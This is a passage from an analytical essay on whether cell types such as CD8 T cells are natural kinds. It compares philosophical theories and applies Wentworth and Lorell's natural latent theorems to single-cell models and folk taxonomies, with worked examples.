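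### Clusters with a mechanism and clusters without one

Richard Boyd proposed a looser account in the late 1980s, in which many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Such a kind consists of traits that often occur together and the mechanisms that keep them together, and no single trait is necessary for membership. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2014) described this account as becoming the received view.

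Wilson and colleagues apply the idea of property clusters to stem cells. A typical stem cell looks unspecialised, renews itself for a long time, gives rise to several other cell types, rarely divides and sits in a particular part of a tissue. There are exceptions, such as blood stem cells, which circulate. Three studies looked for genes that are more active in stem cells than in specialised cells, and their lists had only one gene in common. Wilson and colleagues still count stem cells as a kind, because the traits are correlated and processes in and around the cells sustain the correlation. They expect the kind to have vague boundaries, since cells gradually lose the ability to renew themselves and produce other types as they specialise.

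They also separate basic traits, which cause many others, from surface traits, which mostly help us recognise the kind. They suspect that the proteins on the outside of a stem cell are only surface traits. CD8 is less clear, because it is a convenient marker but also contributes to the cell's function.

A plausible mechanism would explain why the marker and the function usually go together in CD8 T cells. In the thymus, two regulatory proteins, ThPOK and Runx3, suppress each other. ThPOK steers a maturing cell towards the CD4 type, while Runx3 steers it towards CD8 and helps switch on the genes for killing. Gross describes a similar but more general proposal, in which cell types are the patterns of activity that the body's shared network of genes tends to settle into. In *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, Serpico and Guala (2025) emphasize developmental paths rather than steady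 states, using cancer and cell types as a case study, and argue that this better accounts for the gaps between kinds.

The philosopher Matthew Slater began with a view close to Boyd's. In *Cell Types as Natural Kinds* (2013), he notes that biologists learn a great deal about human muscle cells by studying those of mice. A category that supports inferences from one species to another seems to be more than a label. But biologists sort cells by several criteria, and he sketches an account inspired by Boyd's that allows for this.

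Two years later, in *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) turned against the mechanisms, arguing that they are neither sufficient nor necessary for a natural kind. The mechanisms that maintain the liver cells of two people are physically separate, so they can make those cells one kind only if the mechanisms themselves are of one kind. We then need an account of what makes two mechanisms the same kind, which is the original problem again. Slater takes this regress from Carl Craver, who adds that whether to merge or split a kind can depend on which mechanism one looks at. In T cells, for example, the switch between ThPOK and Runx3 separates CD8 from CD4 cells, whereas the machinery for killing would group many CD8 cells with some CD4 cells.

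A mechanism that holds a cluster of properties together doesn't guarantee that the cluster is stable, because the mechanism can fail, as a thermostat does when it loses power. Some clusters are also stable without such a mechanism. Two species of fruit fly that don't interbreed may stay alike simply because they inherited the same traits and little has disturbed them since.

Slater concludes that what matters is the stability itself. He calls a cluster "cliquishly" stable if finding some of its traits in a thing makes it likely that the others are there too. In a slightly simplified form, his condition is:

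p □→ ( ([F₁]x ⇒ [F]x) ∧ ([F₂]x ⇒ [F]x) ∧ … )

Here [F] is the whole cluster, and [F₁], [F₂] and so on are parts of it. [F₁]x ⇒ [F]x means that if x has the traits in the first part, it probably has many of the traits in the whole cluster. The symbol after p means "if p were true, then it would be true that". The condition must hold for every supposition p that is consistent with these links and the laws of nature, and relevant to the science in question. For example, it is relevant to medicine whether a patient would have survived if the ambulance had come sooner, but not whether she would have survived if humans had evolved differently.

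Suppose immunologists list five traits of CD8 T cells and say that a cell has the cluster if it has at least four. Suppose also that 95% of the T cells in a blood sample that carry CD8 and contain granzyme B have the cluster, but only 55% do after a month in a dish. CD8 T cells would then be a kind for someone studying blood, but perhaps not for someone studying cultured cells. Slater accepts this sort of result, and notes that the traits of some cell types may be stable only in the living body. If the five traits varied independently even in blood, CD8 T cells would not be a kind at all.

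The condition does not require any particular cell to keep its traits. A cell could change from one type to another, losing one cluster of traits as it gained the other, and both clusters could still be natural kinds. So the discovery that some cells change type is compatible with the condition, although it undermined the essentialist view that cells commit irreversibly to a type.

Realists dislike that this account makes kinds depend partly on scientists' interests. Slater answers that interests determine which suppositions matter, but not whether the traits hold together under them, so scientists can still be wrong about their kinds. I find a different objection harder to answer.

 

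Khalidi, following the philosopher Lemeire, argues that a bare cluster may be enough for prediction but not for explanation. If CD8 and granzyme B occur together, we can predict one from the other, but we don't know whether altering either one would change the other.

### Causes and cross-cutting kinds

Khalidi therefore still defines kinds by their causal relations but doesn't require a mechanism. If we draw traits as points and causes as arrows between them, a kind is a point, or a small group of points, from which many arrows lead. The pattern has to recur, but not identically each time. Boyd's clusters are a special case in which the causes form a self-maintaining mechanism.

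On this view, Runx3 activity is a better candidate than the CD8 protein for the core of the kind, because more of the cell's other traits depend on it. But if experiments showed that killing depended mainly on a regulator that worked equally well in CD4 cells, "killer T cell" would be a better candidate for a kind than "CD8 T cell".

Some critics complain that this theory admits too many kinds, since any trait that regularly causes another would qualify. Khalidi accepts such minimal kinds, but thinks they are uncommon and sees no reason why having many kinds would make them less real. Ereshefsky and Reydon object that the theory leaves out useful scientific categories that don't track causes, such as one way of classifying bacteria. Khalidi replies that even the microbiologists who use that scheme regard it as a practical convenience. This is a reasonable answer for bacteria, but someone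 who dismissed every awkward category this way would never find a counterexample to the theory.

Kinds in a causal network need not form a single tree. This leads to pluralism, and the philosopher John Dupré defended a strong form of it, in which there may be more natural kinds than human categories can ever capture. Two kinds are cross-cutting if they overlap and neither contains the other. In Khalidi's example, a lobster larva belongs with a honeybee larva in the kind "larva" and with an adult lobster in the kind "lobster". Similarly, a CD8 killer T cell can be grouped with CD4 killers as a killer and with CD8 helpers as a CD8 T cell. A pluralist can accept both groupings, and would give up "CD8 T cell" only if knowing that a cell was one didn't help predict anything else about it.

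Opponents can reply that "larva" is not a real kind, because an animal is a larva only for a time. Biologists reason similarly when they treat a shared pattern of gene activity as a mere state. Khalidi answers that larvae of many species share traits that support prediction and explanation, such as being adapted for feeding rather than reproduction. By the same reasoning, some cell states would be natural kinds, so calling a feature's target a state would not make that target less real.

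Wilson and colleagues are warier of pluralism. They think pluralists often split a kind because its members have no single trait in common, a habit left over from essentialism. Their objection is a good reason not to split CD8 T cells merely because some lack granzyme B. But it doesn't help with killer T cells, where the problem is a second cluster that cuts across the first.

### Classifying by use

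If nature contains many possible groupings, people have to choose among them, and conventionalists think this choice mostly determines which categories we end up with. For example, American and British butchers cut up a cow differently, and neither way is the only correct one.

Gross's criticism of clustering gives conventionalists some support. Cells are similar or different only with respect to chosen properties, and the clustering depends on how much weight each property gets. Two cells of one type may differ in many genes because one is dividing, while a difference in a few genes may change what a cell does. Measuring more properties need not make the classifications converge, which is a problem for some biologists' hope that measuring enough genes will produce a classification free of theoretical assumptions. One defence, which Gross attributes to Tim Lewens, is that overall similarity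 gives a general-purpose classification to refine later, but refining it reintroduces those assumptions.

None of this shows that the groupings are arbitrary. The realist's main argument is that successful categories would be a miracle if they corresponded to nothing in the world. If "CD8 T cell" were only a label, it would be hard to explain why a researcher who sorts cells by one protein can predict how they will respond to a virus. A conventionalist can accept that the regularities are real but hold that we choose which ones to name, and where to draw the boundaries, according to our purposes. *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) notes that anti-realists can even keep the term "natural kind" if they interpret it suitably.

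In *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type*, Lubiana and Nakaya require only that a cell type be a class of cells that is explicitly defined, identifiable and useful. Their definition covers three sorts of cell type besides the technotype. A type in the strict sense belongs to one species, an archetype spans several species, and an infratype belongs to a population within a species. Human CD8 T cells would be a type in the strict sense, and mammalian CD8 T cells an archetype. Either would stop counting as a cell type if biologists could no longer identify the cells or had no theoretical use for the class.

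Usefulness may be too weak a criterion. *Towards a Rational Terminology for Cell Types* (2026) starts from the evolutionary definition of a cell type and proposes names that reflect ancestry. On that view, a class could be useful and still group cells from separate evolutionary lineages. Lubiana and Nakaya could reply that shared ancestry is one of the things that makes a class useful, and that a biologist who needs it can include it in the definition. But the biologist's purpose would still determine what counts as a cell type, which conflicts with the evolutionary view.

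Ian Hacking doubted that the two sides had a common subject. He allowed that some classifications are more natural than others, but wrote in 2007 that "there is no such thing as a natural kind". According to Slater, Hacking relied less on flaws in particular theories than on the number of theories. Philosophers had largely agreed in the 1970s and then split into camps that showed no sign of reuniting, as one might expect if they had nothing definite to study. Slater thinks this is weak evidence, because early researchers also disagreed about electricity, which turned out to be real. But he concedes that a single theory will struggle to both cover every useful scientific category and explain what in the world each category refers to, and he suggests that theories of natural kinds should attempt less. *The Use of Natural Kinds in Evolutionary Developmental Biology* (2013) argues that scientists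 get more done by leaving the term "natural kind" vague and letting each question determine which kinds matter.

Hacking's doubt applies to some arguments about cells. Two people may agree about every cell but disagree about whether CD8 T cells are a natural kind. One may say they are because their traits form a stable cluster, while the other may say they aren't because they have no essence.

### What an independent learner should find

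The theories lead to different predictions about a learner, such as a neural network, that receives data on the same cells as the biologists but not their labels. Philosophers developed these theories to explain how scientists classify things, so the predictions here are inferences from them.

| View | Where the learner and biologists should agree | Result that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
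| Essentialism | On the boundaries of each real type | Learners with adequate data draw different boundaries |
| Property clusters | On the main clusters, but less on cells near the edges | Learners find no clusters in common |
| Causal nodes | On the main clusters, and on their core traits once learners have experimental data | Experimental data does not bring learners closer together |
| Pluralism | On some groupings, with different learners finding different ones | The rival groupings support no predictions of their own |
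| Conventionalism | Only where they share a purpose | Learners with different purposes find the same types |

The essentialist prediction depends on the data capturing the essence of a cell type. If the essence of a CD8 T cell involved its surface proteins, RNA counts might not capture it.

The cluster view closely fits how single-cell models are trained. A network that predicts hidden genes from visible ones has to learn which traits indicate the presence of others, which is the inference Slater's condition describes. We should therefore expect such a network to learn many stable clusters. But it learns only which traits occur together in its training cells, not which would stay together if conditions changed.

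Correlations between traits are also not enough to identify their causes. CD8 and granzyme B could be correlated because Runx3 activity causes both, or because one causes the other. Two networks could therefore find the same cluster but represent different traits as central to it. Data from experiments that switch genes off would help distinguish between the causal explanations.

Pluralism is the hardest view to test, because it is compatible with both agreement and disagreement between a model's concepts and the taxonomy. It makes a substantive claim only if it requires each grouping to predict something that the others don't. A learned feature for killer cells that cut across the CD4 and CD8 labels would meet this requirement if, for instance, it was better than the labels at predicting which cells destroy infected targets in a dish.

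A network's training task is the nearest thing it has to a purpose. Under almost any of these views, two networks trained on the same cells and the same task should agree at least roughly, so their agreement is weak evidence for which view is right. A more informative test would be to train networks on different tasks, such as predicting hidden genes, a cell's response to a drug or its position in a tissue. If the networks still learned the same cell types, conventionalism would be harder to defend.

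Slater comes close to describing this outcome. He borrows the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's idea that a classification is natural if different systems converge on it, and suggests that some categories, such as the electron, would remain useful however a science adjusted its aims. Neurons and muscle cells might pass the same test, since biologists who sort cells by quite different criteria mostly arrive at both categories. CD8 T cells are a less certain case, because a learner trained to predict cell killing might have little use for the distinction between CD8 and CD4.

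## What the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts about cell types

Whewell thought a classification was natural if different systems converged on it, and the natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar claim about minds. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed the hypothesis, and he and David Lorell have since proved theorems about when one learner's concepts must be expressible in terms of another's. For cell types, the theorems are more useful than the hypothesis alone because they set conditions that a particular cell type may or may not meet.

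### Three claims in one

The hypothesis includes the claims that the world abstracts well, meaning that short summaries of a system capture what matters about it at a distance, and that many kinds of minds converge on the same summaries. Wentworth adds a third claim, that these summaries are mostly the concepts people already use.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A single cell's profile can contain tens of thousands of counts. Cells abstract well if a few dozen numbers are enough to predict whatever is predictable about the rest of the cell and its later behaviour. Networks converge if they learn the same few dozen numbers when trained separately. Both could be true even if none of the numbers corresponded to "CD8 T cell", because the networks might all learn gene programs that immunologists have never named. If researchers fail to find an expert category inside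 a network, that is evidence against a match with human concepts, but the other two claims could still be true.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth explained why the world should abstract well. Things interact directly only with their neighbours, so information about one small region has to pass through many steps to reach a distant one, and noise destroys most of it on the way. According to his "telephone theorem", the only information that still matters at a long distance is what each step passes on almost perfectly. The distance can be in time as well as space. A cell's exact RNA counts keep changing, but when a CD8 T cell divides, its daughters are normally CD8 T cells, and so are theirs. That makes cell type a good candidate for information that survives many divisions.

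His case for convergence draws on how children learn words. There are a vast number of ways to sort all possible images into two groups, yet a child learns "apple" from one or two examples, so the child must have picked out the category before hearing the word. Trainee immunologists also learn cell types from a modest number of examples, despite having many possible groupings to choose from. Even 20 genes that are simply on or off allow about a million profiles, and the number of ways to divide those profiles into two groups has more than 300,000 digits. So people share some way of narrowing down the options, but this may be because their brains are alike, in which case a neural network might not share it.

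When AXRP asked which agents should converge, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet address the question.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two learners can make the same predictions in different ways. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a set of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. The die's bias is a latent variable, which a model uses to explain the data but doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

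Their answer starts from two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which here could be two sets of genes from the same cell. A latent Λ mediates between them if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Given Λ, one part provides no further information about the other. For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous ones.

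A latent is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, since any one patch shows it.

A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We would measure the same temperature in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules move in one chunk doesn't help us predict how they move in a distant one.

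Real data meet the conditions only roughly, so we need to measure how far they fall short. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know X₁. It is zero if X₁ determines Λ. The conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is how much knowing X₁ still reduces our uncertainty about X₂ once we know Λ, and it is zero if Λ mediates exactly.

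### What the theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's basic theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between the two gene sets, and R is a variable that we can read from either set. Now fix the value of Λ. The gene sets are independent, yet f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must always agree, because both equal R. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. So R has a single value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ. If the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty still has a limit:

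H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem it must determine which side she noted to within about 0.12 bits.

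A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. This also means that if Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts, each latent is a function of the other, so they have the same concept even if they write it down differently.

The second theorem guarantees that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator that Bob might use. The converse also holds. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ can't tell us anything more about it. The same goes for X₂, so Bob might use either one as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition. A concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate, but Alice can't be sure in advance that it will.

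Earlier versions of the theory allowed latents that stayed partly random even for someone who knew all the data, which made the guarantee weaker and harder to state. The post introducing the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, reports a proof that whenever such a latent exists, a non-random one does too.

Several conditions limit what the theorems imply for an immunologist and a network. The most important is that the two must agree on the observables, meaning they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. A network trained only on RNA counts makes no predictions about surface proteins, so any guarantee covers only RNA. The network must also predict well. One that mostly guesses the average, as scGPT did in one of Kedzierska and colleagues' tests, doesn't agree with an immunologist who understands the data, so the theorems imply nothing about what its features should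 be.

Bob's latents must also mediate, and a network that fills in hidden genes comes close to this by design. Suppose it takes X₁ as input, condenses it into an internal summary and predicts X₂ from the summary. If its predictions are as good as X₁ allows, the summary contains all the information X₁ has about X₂, so it is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell expect a system with limited capacity to keep little beyond the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent if there is one. However, Geneformer predicts each hidden gene separately, so its summary could contain enough information to predict each one and still miss how they vary together.

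The guarantee also covers only what information is present, not how a network represents it. Cell type could be a function of a network's activations and still be spread over many features, with no single direction representing it. Wentworth noted in the AXRP interview that a network could in principle even encrypt its input and decrypt it only at the end without making worse predictions. He expects real networks to avoid this because training favours solutions that survive small changes in the data or the weights. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. A sparse autoencoder that finds no "CD8 T cell" feature therefore doesn't refute the theorems.

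Finally, two parts of the world may have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some fact can be determined from either part alone and the parts are independent given that fact.

### Two sets of genes from one cell

A few invented examples show which cell types would qualify. In each, X₁ and X₂ are two sets of genes from the same cell.

Take two equally common types, CD4 and CD8 T cells, and suppose that each gene set indicates the right type in 99% of cells, with independent errors. Once we know the type, one set reveals nothing about the other, so mediation is exact. Either set alone leaves a little uncertainty:

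H(type | Xᵢ) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

The type is very nearly a natural latent. If a network makes the right predictions and its latents mediate between the genes, those latents leave at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the type, compared with 1 bit before looking at any genes. Someone who could read the latents could name the type correctly in at least 92% of cells.

The gene sets need to be reasonably large for this to work, just as 1,000 flips reveal much more about a coin's bias than one flip does. Suppose only one of the two types expresses a certain marker gene, and sequencing misses it in half of that type's cells. A count of zero could then come from either type, and the average uncertainty about a cell's type is 0.69 bits. With seven such genes, missed independently of one another, the average falls to 0.03 bits.

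But the misses may not be independent, because uneven RNA capture raises or lowers a cell's counts in both gene sets together. Both sets then carry information about how well the cell's RNA was captured, so they are no longer independent given cell type alone. The natural latent, if there is one, must also include capture quality. The definition of a natural latent covers facts about the measurement as well as facts about the cell, so technical features in a network can be as natural, in this sense, as biological ones.

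Now suppose there are four equally common stages, and that both gene sets reveal the stage without error, but biologists have only two names, each covering two stages. The name is perfectly redundant. It doesn't mediate, because among cells with the same name, each gene set still reveals which of the two stages the other one will show:

I(X₁; X₂ | name) = 1 bit

The natural latent here is the stage. The names can be recovered from the stages, but not vice versa. If a network learned the stages and its features divided an expert category, that division would be the natural one.

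The upper levels of any taxonomy fail this standard because they leave out differences between subtypes. "T cell", for example, leaves out whatever distinguishes CD4 from CD8 T cells. One proposal for keeping broad categories is to treat the typical profiles of cell types, instead of genes, as the parts. "T cell" would then be whatever the profiles of different kinds of T cell have in common. Each level of the Cell Ontology could be natural over a different set of parts, and a network's features might match one level but not another.

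Gradients are harder to deal with. We can picture the cell cycle, the loop in which a cell grows and divides, as a clock face with 12 equally common positions. Each gene set indicates either the true position or one of the two next to it, with equal probability, and the two sets' errors are independent. Biologists divide the clock into equal arcs and name each one.

| Number of names | Bits that one gene set reveals about the other, given the name | Bits of uncertainty about the name, given one gene set |
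|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.58 |

Coarse names fail mediation and fine names fail redundancy, and no other naming scheme would meet both conditions exactly. The readings for neighbouring positions overlap, so any variable that could be determined with certainty from each gene set would need to have the same value all the way round the clock. It would then fail mediation, because a constant can't explain the correlation between the gene sets.

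The same is probably true of the cortical neurons that change gradually with depth. The theorems give no reason to expect a network to reproduce the experts' boundaries there, or two networks to draw the same ones. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's view that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so that one mind can't have a concept that is almost but not quite the same as another's. Measuring more genes would make the readings more precise and restore a natural latent, but that latent would be a neuron's position on the gradient, not the named section it falls in.

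The report opened with a feature active in some CD4 and some CD8 T cells. Describing that case takes two facts about each cell, its lineage (CD4 or CD8) and its activation state (resting or activated). Suppose these facts are independent, each divides the cells evenly, and both gene sets reveal both facts. The natural latent is then the pair. Either fact alone would leave 1 bit of the gene sets' shared information unexplained.

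A network with the pair has enough information to recover lineage, but under the theorem any relabelling of the four combinations of lineage and activation is equivalent. The combinations can be divided into two equal groups by lineage, by activation, or in an odd third way that puts activated CD4 cells with resting CD8 cells. Any two of these divisions determine the third, so a network could use any two. The theorem gives no reason to call lineage the "type" and activation the "state".

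If only X₂ shows activation, activation is no longer redundant, and lineage alone mediates because it is all that the two gene sets have in common. So a biologist could make lineage the natural latent by choosing suitable genes.

A less arbitrary option is to compare the same cell at two times. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system in which one component almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. The lasting component is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. Biologists usually separate type from state in a similar way, by permanence.

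It also shows when type and state should separate. Suppose a T cell has a 5% chance each day of switching between resting and activated, and never changes lineage. After 30 days, its original activation hardly matters, and lineage explains all but about 0.001 bits of the information shared by the earlier and later profiles. After five days, lineage leaves 0.27 bits unexplained. Adding the original activation to the latent would account for those bits, but it can't be reliably recovered from the later profile, which leaves 0.73 bits of uncertainty about it. Type and state separate cleanly only when state changes much faster than type, and only if we compare profiles over a period long enough for the original state to stop mattering but too short for type to be likely to change.

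Geneformer and scGPT can't learn from comparisons of the same cell at different times, because sequencing destroys the cell. Their training data captures each cell at a single moment, when both gene sets may well show activation, so we should expect them to represent activation about as readily as lineage.

### What the members of a type share

A concept such as "CD8 T cell" includes general knowledge about the type as well as a way to tell whether a particular cell belongs to it. Wentworth's example of this general knowledge is the typical genome sequence of a tree species. The sequence is a natural latent over groups of trees. Any moderately large group is enough to estimate it, and once we know it, one group reveals almost nothing more about another. People can have a concept of a latent, and reason about it, without knowing its value. Long before anyone could read DNA, they could tell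 that something must carry the information that made the trees of one species so alike.

The genome can't play the same role for cell types, because a person's neurons and T cells have the same genome. The closest equivalent is probably the combination of regulatory proteins that is active in a type and keeps itself active, as when Runx3 suppresses ThPOK in a CD8 T cell. The chemical marks on DNA that cells copy when they divide may also contribute. In the evolutionary definition of a cell type, the core regulatory complex has roughly this role.

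If this is right, cell types should be less sharply defined than species, because a regulatory setting is easier to change than a genome. Airway club cells, for example, can turn back into basal cells. The setting may also contain very little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 6 billion bits. A learner that already had the genome and a model of how cells use it would only need to identify which setting a cell was in, and picking one entry from a list as long as the Cell Ontology takes less than 12 bits. Geneformer and scGPT don't receive the genome's sequence, so they have to learn what each setting does from the counts. Two networks could learn this to different degrees even if they distinguished the same settings.

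The natural latent also depends on which samples a researcher compares. T cells that descend from the same mature T cell normally carry the same receptor for recognising their target, and all the cells from one donor share that donor's genetic variants. If two samples come from one donor, both contain information about these receptors and variants, so that information becomes part of the natural latent. Comparing samples from different donors removes it. Comparing samples from different laboratories should likewise remove the traces of any one laboratory's methods.

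### Objections

All of this depends on how we divide the world into parts, and critics have pointed out that redundancy can disappear when we describe the same data differently. Suppose two genes are always either both on (1, 1) or both off (0, 0), so we can infer the state of one from the other. We could instead describe the same cells by the average of the two genes and the difference between them. The average is 1 or 0 and the difference is always 0, so knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. No information has been lost, but the natural latent between the parts is now empty. Physicists make a similar change when they replace the positions of two particles with their centre of mass and the distance between them.

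Wentworth replies that space and time give a preferred way to divide things up, because physical influences are local. This works better for cells, which are separate objects, than for genes. Two sets of genes in one cell are not far apart in any useful sense, and rescaling and principal component analysis, which usually precede clustering, mix them together. A sensible precaution would be to divide the genes at random many times and trust only the latents that appear in nearly every division.

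Another worry is circularity, because we estimate the general properties of CD8 T cells from a sample of CD8 T cells, but we need those properties to choose the sample. Wentworth replies that clustering algorithms face the same problem and still reach an answer. Suppose six cells have activity levels of 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 for some gene, and we start with the poor guess that two types have averages of 1 and 2. Assigning each cell to the nearer average puts the first cell in one group and the other five in the second, which gives new averages of 1 and 7. Reassigning the cells puts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 9, 10 and 11 in the other, and further rounds don't change the groups. Starting from averages of 10 and 11 leads to the same groups.

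The circularity is harmless here because the gap between the groups is wide and we had already decided to look for two types. Without that decision, the same cells can have several stable groupings, such as when a biologist runs the Leiden algorithm at different resolutions. Someone also has to choose which genes to measure. Wentworth expects good categories to come out much the same for most choices. This is a reasonable test, but a contested cell type could fail it.

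Another problem is that some information exists only in combinations. You can't tell from a single atom that it came from a dog. Suppose two genes are each active in half of cells, independently, and a cell's type depends on whether exactly one of them is active. The two genes together determine the type, but either gene alone gives no information about it, so the type fails redundancy completely. CD8 T cells are a little like this, because immunologists identify them by the absence of CD4 as well as the presence of CD8.

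Wentworth accepts that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts and treats the problem as open. One idea is to require only that most random subsets containing perhaps 2% of the parts reveal the concept. For Geneformer's vocabulary of 20,271 genes, 2% is about 405 genes, which may well be enough to identify a T cell. But the obvious version of this condition fails, because someone can construct artificial systems in which any 2% of the parts reveal a fact but no single part carries any information about it. He suspects that limiting how much information each part can hold would exclude such systems.

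Some critics suspect there are too many natural abstractions for the idea to be useful. Any collection of cells may have its own latent, including the activated CD8 T cells from one donor's gut, and a learner with limited capacity can't represent them all. Wentworth claims only that a generally intelligent mind can pick up the natural abstractions it needs, not that every mind tracks all of them. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because if a network has no feature for an expert category, a defender can always say it didn't need one.

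*Abstractions are not Natural* is one of several similar critiques, which commonly object that useful summaries depend on the observer. Pressure is a useful summary of a gas for creatures that can't follow single molecules, but a creature with other senses might need a different one. Wentworth agrees that an observer's senses matter but thinks goals matter much less. Even someone who cares only about where one molecule will be later usually can't do better than knowing the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, because chaos soon makes any finer measurement they could take useless. He also argues that intelligent agents build instruments to detect what their senses miss, so they end up tracking much the same things.

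Immunologists did this when they built machines to sort cells by their surface proteins. But Geneformer can't build an instrument, and people chose its data. The objection therefore largely holds for networks like it, and we should expect them to share our categories only as far as RNA reveals them.

The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but by early 2023, after more than three years of work on natural abstractions, critics could find no major experimental test. They also pointed out that none of the theorems showed that real systems have short summaries, which he largely conceded. He replied to the criticism about the lack of experiments that he had run some fairly simple checks on small image-recognition networks and wanted to find the right concepts before producing evidence to persuade others. The 2025 update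 to *The Plan*, his account of the research programme, proposes to get feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems.

Cells would be a good system to check, and parts of the check are simple. A researcher could train one classifier to predict cell type from X₁ and another to predict it from X₂. Their average error on new cells, measured in bits, would be an upper bound on how far the type falls short of redundancy. The researcher could then give a network the cell type and see whether adding X₁ improves its predictions of X₂. A large improvement would mean that the type doesn't mediate between the gene sets, because they share information that the experts' label leaves out.

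## Whether people and models converge on the same categories

Whether learned concepts match cell types depends on whether separate learners agree with one another and whether they agree with the experts' taxonomy. These two questions are easy to confuse. Most of the evidence from neural networks concerns the first, and most of the evidence from people concerns the second.

### Two kinds of agreement

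The answers can combine in four ways, and each bears differently on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

| | Learners match the experts | Learners don't match the experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Learners agree with one another** | Fits the whole hypothesis, though shared training data could produce the same result | Fits the claim that minds converge, but not the claim that people already have the concepts. The learners may also share an error |
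| **Learners disagree with one another** | The data contain the experts' category, but a learner can do without it | The data may contain no natural abstraction here, or the learners may be poor |

The lower-left combination, in which learners match the experts but not one another, can arise only when the match with the experts is partial, because learners that match the experts exactly must also match one another. Two networks that each agree with the experts about 90% of cells can disagree with each other about at most 20%, but if each agrees with the experts about only 60%, they could disagree with each other about 80%. Two networks might also both separate T cells from B cells, as immunologists do, and then divide the T cells in incompatible ways.

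This reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because two networks can agree about every cell and both differ from the experts. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that the experts are right. Where cells vary along a gradient, disagreement among networks and experts would be unsurprising, because the natural latent theorems give no reason to prefer any particular boundary.

### Folk names for plants and animals

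Ethnobiologists study how different societies classify living things. Many have compared folk categories with scientific ones, usually using everyday names such as "oak", "catfish" and "robin". The anthropologist Brent Berlin and his colleagues estimated that a language typically has around 500 such names, many of which belong to a few broader groups such as "tree" or "bird".

Folk categories of plants and animals often match scientific ones closely. The philosopher Ludwig collects the main figures in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*. In 1966, Diamond reported that 85% of 110 bird categories used by the Fore people of Papua New Guinea corresponded exactly to scientific ones. Berlin and colleagues found that 61% of the everyday plant categories of the Tzeltal Maya in Mexico corresponded to scientific species. For Tzeltal animal categories, Hunn's figures ranged from 44% to 92% depending on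 the counting method, and the highest was for vertebrates.

These percentages measure only the share of folk categories that have a scientific counterpart. They don't show how many local species have a folk name, so a language with names for only ten conspicuous birds could score 100%.

People also agree with one another about categories. Berlin describes emptying a basket of Amazonian bird skins onto a table and asking students to sort them. The students' piles resembled each other's and those of ornithologists and of the Huambisa and Aguaruna peoples of northern Peru. But they all have human eyes and brains, so their agreement is limited evidence about what a very different mind would do.

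A case from southern India is harder to explain by shared eyesight. Botanists recognised seven species in a group of grasses in the Western Ghats, while the local Irula people recognised eight. DNA analysis then identified one of the Irula categories, *sunai pul*, as a separate species that the botanists had missed. This is only one grass, but DNA analysis is a very different method from sorting plants by eye.

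Elsewhere the two kinds of classification differ. The Tzeltal divide large fungi into fleshy ones that grow on the ground and ones that grow on trees or rotting wood. Their category *bol lu'* covers all mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala classify bats with birds.

Ludwig argues that neither realists nor conventionalists can explain this mixture. A realist might say that villagers and zoologists agree because they name the same natural kinds, which explains the birds but not the mushrooms. The realist could add that folk categories are mistaken wherever they differ from scientific ones. This is plausible for *bol lu'*, because you can infer little about a mushroom from its membership in that category except that you shouldn't eat it. It is less plausible for the group of bats and birds, whose members typically share wings, light bones, a high metabolism,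 similar predators and a role in spreading seeds. The Itza' pay more attention to ecology than Western zoologists traditionally have, and for them the group supports many predictions.

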